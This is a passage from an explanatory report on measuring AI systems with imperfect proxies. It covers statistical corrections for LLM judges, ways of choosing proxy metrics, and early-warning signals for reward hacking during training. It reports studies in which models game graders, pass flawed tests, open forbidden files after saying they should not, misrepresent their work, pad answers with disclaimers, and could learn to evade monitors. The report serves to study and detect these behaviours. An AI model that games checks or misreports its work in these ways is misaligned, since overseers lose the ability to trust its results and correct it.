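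The weight is one divided by the chance that the team would pick that patch. A reviewer who picks patches because they look suspicious doesn't know those chances, so weighting can't correct the estimate. Choosing what to check next based on earlier results also causes problems. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most correction methods for AI evaluation assume that nobody does this, though some newer ones allow it.

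### Prediction-powered inference

The checked items can also correct the proxy's score on everything else. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. For a pass rate, it works like this:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all items − gap on the checked items

Suppose a model judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 patches. People check a random 200 and find that 20 per cent of the 200 are false passes and 2 per cent are false fails. The estimated gap is 18 points, so the corrected pass rate is 62 per cent.

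The corrected rate has two sources of sampling error. The judge's pass rate p comes from N patches and the gap comes from n, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance that amounts to

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N + (a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

Here the standard error is √(0.000016 + 0.000938), or 3.1 points. Nearly all of it comes from the small number of human checks, so having the judge grade another 10,000 patches would hardly help. Using only the 200 human verdicts would have given a standard error of 3.4 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 47 more human verdicts would.

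A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than no judge at all. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, which it chooses to make the standard error as small as possible. The weight is about 0.64 for the judge in the example and zero for a judge whose verdicts are random. If the true pass rate is 62 per cent and people check 200 patches, the standard errors are:

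| Judge | False passes | False fails | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Passes a random 80% | 30% | 12% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| The judge in the example | 20% | 2% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| A much better judge | 4% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends estimating it in advance with this formula:

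effective number of human labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the example, ρ² is 0.29, so the 200 labels are equivalent to about 278. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using once ρ² reaches about 0.4, where it adds the equivalent of roughly 50% more labels, and isn't worth using below 0.2. Arawjo also advises having people label at least 30 items for each model or condition, and never fewer than 15.

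Judge models can replace the fewest human labels when evaluating the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

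They also show how a fairly accurate judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more. Each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a disagreement, so A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85, and the judge gives the better model the lower score.

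### Corrections to model judges in practice

Researchers often skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo tested this reasoning on 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. A panel of six model judges had "substantial agreement" with trained human raters by a standard measure. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the difference was not significant in the human scores for all the essays (p = 0.47) or in the corrected test (p = 0.31). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 on a five-point scale. An error that small hardly affects agreement on any one essay, but a test on hundreds of essays can detect it, and it then looks like a real difference in quality.

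For ratings on a scale, Arawjo's simulations gave the most false findings when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9, which people would normally call excellent. A likely reason is that a less noisy judge repeats its bias more consistently.

Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used 10 per cent of the votes for each pair of models (41 to 49 votes) and hid the rest. With one correction, PPI++, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should. In some cases, intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained it. But the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

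An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good work it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad work it rejects:

corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The judge in the example passes 97 per cent of good patches and rejects 47 per cent of bad ones, so J is 0.44 and the corrected rate is again 62 per cent. But dividing by J magnifies the sampling error, giving a standard error of 5.5 points, which is larger than the error from the human labels alone. The method is still attractive because sensitivity and specificity seem to describe the judge and not the model it judges, so a team might measure them once and reuse them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that human labels are costly, so developers collect them in advance and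 keep using them as the evaluation data change. The correction remains valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, and not on which model wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where that assumption fails badly. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. When a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers, J was 0.38 for Qwen's but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

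| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its interval put the wrong model clearly ahead. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the models were nearly equal, the PPI++ intervals contained the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting any comparison. This requires some human labels for every model, which reduces the savings from sharing error rates.

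*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes fitting the relationship between judge scores and true scores on one model, then checking a few true scores from each other model to see whether the relationship still holds. In the paper's test on 4,961 prompts, it held for three variants of the original model. For a deliberately unhelpful variant, the fitted relationship overestimated the average true score by 0.31, and the check detected this. The "true" scores came from GPT-5, so the test shows that the procedure can predict a stronger model's scores, but not necessarily a person's.

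All these corrections also require keeping the labelled sample separate from the examples used to improve the judge. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 human verdicts, its error on those 200 will be smaller than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. Perfect agreement on a small sample doesn't prove much, because a judge that errs on 10 per cent of items has about a 4 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 30.

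### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A team choosing among several proxies for its next decision needs to know whether changes that raise a proxy also raise the outcome. A strong correlation between the two across users or models isn't enough to show this. For example, helpful comments can predict good patches without making them better.

Past experiments can show this. Suppose a developer has tried four changes to a coding agent and measured each one's effect, in percentage points:

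| Change | Judge's approval | Tests passed | Maintainers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training examples | +6 | +3 | +4 |
| More time per task | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| More confident reports | +8 | 0 | −1 |
| Smaller model | −2 | −5 | −4 |

The effects on tests correlate at 0.97 with the effects on acceptance, while the effects on the judge's approval correlate at only 0.27. The tests are the better guide for these changes, even if the judge agrees better with the maintainers on individual patches. Medical statisticians similarly separate association across individuals from association across trials, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*.

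Real experiments measure these effects with noise, and the noise in the two measurements is often correlated. If the group with the new feature happens to include unusually keen users, both activity and retention will look better there. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with simulated data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise has twice the variance of the effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, which makes a poor proxy look better than it is. The paper's method estimates the noise within each experiment and removes its contribution.

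They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / effect variance)

where r is the correlation between the true effects. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because noise shrinks as the number of users grows:

| | r | Noise ÷ effect variance | Quality | Quality with 16 times as many users |
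|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Proxy B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. Their combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30 on held-out experiments, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single proxy. Even the best of these is weak. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a proxy with a correlation of 0.30 moves in the right direction about 60 per cent of the time, although many of the errors would come from changes with almost no effect.

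A team can sometimes combine the proxy and the outcome instead of choosing one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) studies cases where an experiment measures both but the outcome is very noisy. At Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. Across 15 experiments, the best weight on plays was zero in experiments with fewer than about 2 million users per group, 48 per cent with 5 million, and about 90 per cent with 25 million.

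When Chou's simulations relied on the proxy alone, the share of changes with no effect on the outcome that were wrongly approved usually rose as the experiments grew. A larger experiment more reliably detects an increase in clicks, even when the change has no effect on plays.

These methods assume that the next experiment will resemble the earlier ones. A high correlation across past changes doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox for a new kind of change. It is also weak evidence about a long training run that optimises the proxy much harder than any single experiment did.

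### Noisy references and old corrections

The corrected estimate can be no better than the reference measure. Suppose the tests are perfect and 80 per cent of patches are good, but reviewers give the wrong verdict on one patch in ten. Of every 100 patches, they will reject 8 good ones and accept 2 bad ones, so the tests will appear to overstate success by 6 points. Two reviewers who err independently at this rate would disagree on 18 per cent of patches, so having two people check some of the same patches can reveal the problem, though not a bias they share. METR's comparison with human patches that projects had already merged partly addresses shared bias, because maintainers should apply the same bias to both sets of patches.

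Corrections also go out of date when the judge changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model judges grade machine learning research proposals. One new judge was more lenient, which a team can partly fix by adjusting its scores. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, and no adjustment can recover the differences among those proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings before trusting a new version.

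When the tasks change, a team can sometimes reweight its old labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this is valid if only the mix of tasks has changed, the relationship between the judge's scores and the true verdicts has stayed the same within each kind of task, and the old sample included every kind. A new model or more training can easily change that relationship, as Li found when reusing older coding agents' error rates for newer ones.

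Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains the agent further, and the judge's pass rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Subtracting the old 18-point gap gives 72 per cent, apparently a 10-point improvement. But if the agent has learned to produce bad patches that the judge passes, the new patches might include 31 per cent false passes and 1 per cent false fails, which would put the true rate at 60 per cent. Another 200 human checks would estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is precise enough to rule out 72 per cent but not to tell whether the agent has become slightly worse.

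## Trials of early-warning signals during training

Two hundred human checks at every checkpoint would be too expensive for most teams, so they would like a cheaper signal for deciding when to check. The signal has to appear far enough before divergence begins for somebody to act on it, and it must not appear during healthy runs.

Suppose 10 of 100 training runs diverge, and a warning goes off in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the 90 healthy runs. A team that abandons every run with a warning will lose 9 healthy runs and stop only 8 diverging ones. Checking more often increases the risk of false alarms. If a signal has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, independently of the others, it will go off at least once in 63 per cent of healthy runs with 100 checkpoints.

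The evidence should also come from runs that researchers did not use to design the signal, because anyone who looks back over a failed run can find something that rose shortly before the failure. Karwowski and colleagues proved that their stopping rule works, given a bound on the proxy's error. The signals tried on language models have no such proof, so the evidence for them comes entirely from tests.

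### Charts that look healthy

Most teams already track the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model. The average reward also rises when a model exploits the grader, and the KL divergence can stay small while something important changes.

Both charts would have been reassuring in an experiment by Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Early in the run, the figures were:

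| Training step | Average reward | KL divergence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.0009 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.0020 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.0073 | 33.3% |

The last column comes from 84 held-out questions, on which the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28. The KL figures may look small partly because training programs often log the average per token, and these answers were more than 100 tokens long.

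By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. The model was told to end each response with a line giving the answer, and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. Responses had grown until they reached the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the last line, so the model had not necessarily become worse at law. Counting the responses without an answer would have revealed the problem without requiring any legal knowledge.

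Charts can also look normal when the training program is faulty. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, that made the program calculate its adjustments wrongly while the loss fell as usual. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj distinguishes failures like this, which none of the available training signals could have revealed, from failures that a team misses because it never set up the right measurement. The missing legal answers belong to the second group.

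### Comparing the proxy with the reference during training

Sahoo and Shenk tested two ways to compare the proxy with a reference measure throughout a run. Their reference score was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The *rolling correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the two scores over a recent window of outputs:

rolling correlation at t = corr(proxy scores, reference scores) from t − W to t

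Here W is the length of the window. The *regret gap* compares how much the two averages have changed since the start. If P(t) and T(t) are the smoothed averages of the proxy and the reference, then

regret gap at t = [P(t) − P(0)] − α[T(t) − T(0)]

The number α converts the reference to the proxy's scale. It is the covariance of P and T divided by the variance of T, both computed over the first tenth of the run. The method assumes that P and T still move together during that period. If α is 2, a rise of 0.5 in the reference accounts for a rise of 1 in the proxy, and any further rise in the proxy adds to the regret gap.

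In the legal experiment, the rolling correlation stayed near zero, often dipped below it, and ended at −0.02. The regret gap rose unevenly from zero, approached 2 at times, and ended at 1.10. Because the correlation was low throughout, it gave no warning that something had changed. It would have been more useful before the run, as a reason not to train on this proxy.

Even with a better proxy, a correlation can miss divergence completely. Here are invented scores for three answers early in a run and three later:

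| | Proxy scores | Reference scores | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Late | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 7 |

In the late window, the proxy scores every answer 7 points too high. This doesn't affect the correlation, which depends only on whether the better answers in the window also get higher proxy scores.

The correlation can also fall when nothing is wrong. Suppose the proxy equals the reference plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the reference scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.97. If training makes the answers more alike and the standard deviation of the reference scores shrinks to 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.37, although the proxy is as accurate as before. A model that becomes uniformly good could therefore trigger a false warning. If all the scores in a window are equal, the correlation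 is undefined. A narrower spread of scores probably affected the legal experiment too, because by the end about 89 per cent of the responses had a reference score of 0.

The regret gap does detect the steady error in the table. With α = 1, it is (9 − 5) − (2 − 5) = 7. But it depends on the proxy and the reference improving together in the first tenth of the run, which sets α. In the legal experiment, that period was about 48 steps, and accuracy was already falling by the end of it. If the proxy rises while the reference falls during that period, α is negative, and later falls in the reference make the regret gap smaller. With α = −1, the same example gives 4 − 3 = 1.

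The choice of reference score also hid most of the damage. Before training, about 50 per cent of responses were correct and 40 per cent were wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7 per cent were correct and 4 per cent were wrong, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the reference score fell by only 0.07 because wrong answers also became much rarer.

Sahoo and Shenk calculated both signals after a single run had finished, so the results don't show how much warning either would give. Because the questions had known answers, Sahoo and Shenk could score every response without extra work, and a team that can do this can just plot accuracy instead.

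### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues built a detector that needs no reference scores. It is a language model agent that reads a log of the prompts, answers, rubrics and scores from training. It compares early and late answers, guesses what shortcut the trained model may have learned, measures how common that shortcut is at steps in between, and narrows down when it began to spread.

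The researchers tested the detector on the six CHERRL runs that had diverged because of a bias they had added to the judge. They didn't give it the bias, the clean scores or the onset of divergence. For comparison, they gave the same logs to Claude Code with an Opus model. They also tried a simpler monitor that read three of the trained model's answers, with its reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

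| Tasks and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
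| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |

The detection agent's estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, and four of the six fell within the range. The procedure seems to matter as well as the model, since Claude Code's average error was 33 steps when it ran on the same Qwen model. Giving the simple monitor the training scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

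It also has to search thoroughly. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated an onset at step 631 instead of 116. A detector can also date an onset correctly but misidentify the shortcut. A second version of the detector dated the onset of self-praise in the health answers to within one step but described the shortcut as a formatting template. A developer who relied on that description would have tried to fix the wrong part of the judge.

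These results are good evidence that an agent can work out afterwards when a shortcut began, but the experiment didn't test early warning. The agent had the whole log, including hundreds of steps after some of the onsets, so its estimate of step 454 for an onset at step 460 doesn't mean it would have raised an alarm at step 454. Wang and colleagues also tested only runs that diverged and left out the two that didn't, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

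### Asking the model about the loophole

If a model has to understand a loophole before regularly exploiting it, testing that understanding might give an earlier warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, or PRIME, tested this on programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model, to pass an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and used a complete set of tests as the reference.

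At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same problems and finished solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and, if it could pass while being wrong, how. Two other language models graded each reply from 0 to 5. Among solutions that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones, the PRIME score is the share for which all three replies got at least 4.

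| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Replies about correctness reach their threshold |
| 47 | Replies about the tests' verdict reach theirs |
| About 100 | The true pass rate peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Replies about how a wrong solution could pass reach theirs |
| 124 | The PRIME score reaches 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking begins |

Beigi and colleagues counted hacking as sustained once at least 25 per cent of the model's new solutions passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones at two evaluations in a row. The PRIME score gave a warning 40 steps before that point, but the true pass rate had started to fall about 24 steps before the warning. It eventually dropped to 0.12, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests reached 0.86. Running the complete tests on a sample of solutions at every checkpoint might have revealed the decline sooner than the PRIME score did.

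The score did add something to what the model's current behaviour revealed. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their hacking rate and PRIME score, then looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5 to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score was at higher risk than one that hacked fairly often but had a low score. However, later checkpoints tend to have higher scores and are also closer to the onset, so the number of training steps might predict much of the same increase. A fair trial would compare the score's forecasts with forecasts based on training steps alone, and would fix the threshold in advance. Beigi and colleagues call their threshold of 0.35 a descriptive choice, although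 they report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events.

They also trained other sizes of the Qwen model and models from the Llama and OLMo families. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with high PRIME scores and hacked in roughly half of their solutions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion, ended with a score of 0.10 and hacked in 8 per cent. A low score in a run with little hacking is encouraging, but one run is too few to estimate a false alarm rate, especially since a small model may just be worse at answering the questions.

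Another experiment suggests that the score measures a model's ability to hack more than whether it is about to do so. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues began using the complete tests to reward a copy of the model. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps after the switch, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer therefore can't use a high score to judge whether a repair to the grader has worked, though it may indicate how quickly hacking would return if another loophole opened.

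Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same knowledge in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for poorly graded replies from the average for highly graded ones, then measured how far each checkpoint's activations pointed in the resulting direction. This signal rose a few steps before the model's replies improved. Removing the three directions they found this way cut hacking by 26 percentage points, which suggests that the directions influence hacking, although ordinary failures became more common. But the researchers found the directions at step 200, after hacking had begun, so a developer could use them as a warning only if directions from one run also worked in the next.

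Reading the model's written reasoning is simpler but reveals less. About a third of the loophole explanations the questions drew out did not appear in the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. *Why do models task game* reports a similar difficulty with agents that misrepresent their work. Their reasoning often includes a remark that they will now summarise what they did, but no plan to mislead.

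### Signals from the reward model

One way to detect when a learned reward model is unreliable is to train several and measure how much their scores differ. If five models score an ordinary answer between 7 and 8 but a strange one between 2 and 10, the high scores for the strange answer are probably errors. Developers can send such answers to a person for review, or use the lowest of the five scores as the reward.

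Disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error that they all share. If people preferred longer answers in the comparisons used for training, five reward models may all give a padded answer a high score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Steady agreement is therefore only weak reassurance, even though growing disagreement is a reason to investigate.

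Beigi and colleagues cite another method, InfoRM (Miao and colleagues, 2024), which uses a single reward model and flags answers whose internal representation in that model deviates from the usual pattern. This might catch answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. It is probably less useful for familiar-looking answers that the model scores too highly, and it could also flag a harmless change of style. A trial of either signal as a warning should therefore include runs in which the answers change a lot and really improve.

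### Planted opportunities

Developers can also test whether a model will take a shortcut by giving it the chance. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) does this with programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. For example, the instructions for a calendar program might require appointments to keep their times, while the test requires them to move by an hour. No program can satisfy both, so any pass means that the agent went against the instructions, and the pass rate measures cheating without a judge. However, this measure may also count an agent that reasonably decides the task is broken, fixes it and openly reports the fix.

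Other benchmarks use tasks that are possible but include a deliberate shortcut, so the evaluator needs a way to detect when a model takes it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, a model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark the Center for AI Safety published in September, gives agents tasks in ten categories, from mathematics to creative writing. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, but the image's data include a reference to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the reference doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails. The prompts make it clear that the user expects honest work but usually don't list what is forbidden.

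Agents' stated intentions were a poor guide to what they did. After several of its protein designs had failed, Claude Opus 5 found where a colleague's designs were stored. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file with its next command. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested didn't cheat less often.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model didn't find the shortcut. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they did find. A benchmark should report both how often a model finds the clues and how often it acts on those it finds, since a more capable version of the same model may find them all.

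### Why two benchmarks give such different rates

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a benchmark with 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also gives the rates for Grok and Gemini. In CheatBench, the lowest rate was 11.2 per cent and most were above 45:

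| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 4.1% |

The most striking differences are between versions of the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 may be far more honest than their predecessors, but these figures can't establish that because neither benchmark tested both the old and new versions. For the three models that both benchmarks tested, each model's cheating rate differs by 7 to 27 points between the two. Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than Grok and Gemini on both benchmarks, but which of those two cheats more depends on the benchmark.

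The mix of tasks could explain much of the remaining difference. Opus 5.5 cheated on 62 per cent of CheatBench's mathematical research tasks and never in five of the other categories. Without the mathematics category, its average would be 5.6 per cent, close to Gray Swan's figure. CheatBench's average also includes a sycophancy score, which measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion rather than how often it cheats.

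Rates also depend on the *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own harness with a general one, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly. The wording of the task also affects cheating. In a chess task, agents cheated far less when asked to demonstrate their ability against other players than when asked to beat the best chess programs. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found a similar sensitivity to wording in four other scenarios. In CheatBench, telling agents not to cheat, or to do their own work, often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to do its own work.

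An earlier test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found reward hacking rates of 0 to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to monitor its ordinary cybersecurity tests for cheating, without planting opportunities to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent for five models. The institute regards these as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

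These percentages are most useful for comparing models, or checkpoints, under identical conditions. None of them is a model's general rate of cheating. Even a low rate can matter if opportunities to cheat are common. An agent that cheats at 0.8 per cent of opportunities has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each is independent.

CheatBench and Gray Swan's benchmark both test finished models, so they don't measure how early a warning would come during training. A developer could run the same tasks at every checkpoint and watch for a rise in cheating, but it is an open question whether that rise would come before the model starts exploiting its real grader. A model might also learn a shortcut specific to that grader without becoming more willing to open forbidden files.

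### When the warning becomes a target

One objection to warning signals is that they are themselves proxies, so they should fail once developers optimise them. The problem is most serious when the signal becomes part of the reward, as with a judge of patches or work reports. Phan and colleagues cite a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned to satisfy an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Mantas Mazeika, one of the CheatBench researchers, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that the risk of models learning to evade monitors had been mainly theoretical until recently.

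Keeping the signal out of the reward helps, but using it to select runs can have the same effect as training on it. Suppose every run against a flawed grader ends in hacking, and a detector misses one such run in five. A developer who keeps restarting with small changes until the detector flags nothing will need five runs on average and will end up with a model that hacks, even though the detector hasn't changed and no model has tried to deceive it.

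A signal can fail even when nobody optimises it, if it resembles the proxy too closely. To help detect over-optimisation, Sahoo and Shenk designed a score from 0 to 1 for how lawyerly an answer looks. It used the same three features as the training reward and depended mostly on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, leaving nearly every answer close to the maximum, so it could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. They conclude that a diagnostic should be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

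Warnings are still useful despite this objection, because stopping a run to read some answers puts far less pressure on the signal than training against it does. The safest use of an alarm is to prompt the developer to collect reference scores and repair the grader. If the developer then restarts the run, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it was the first time, and a new sample of reference scores is a better test of whether the repair worked.
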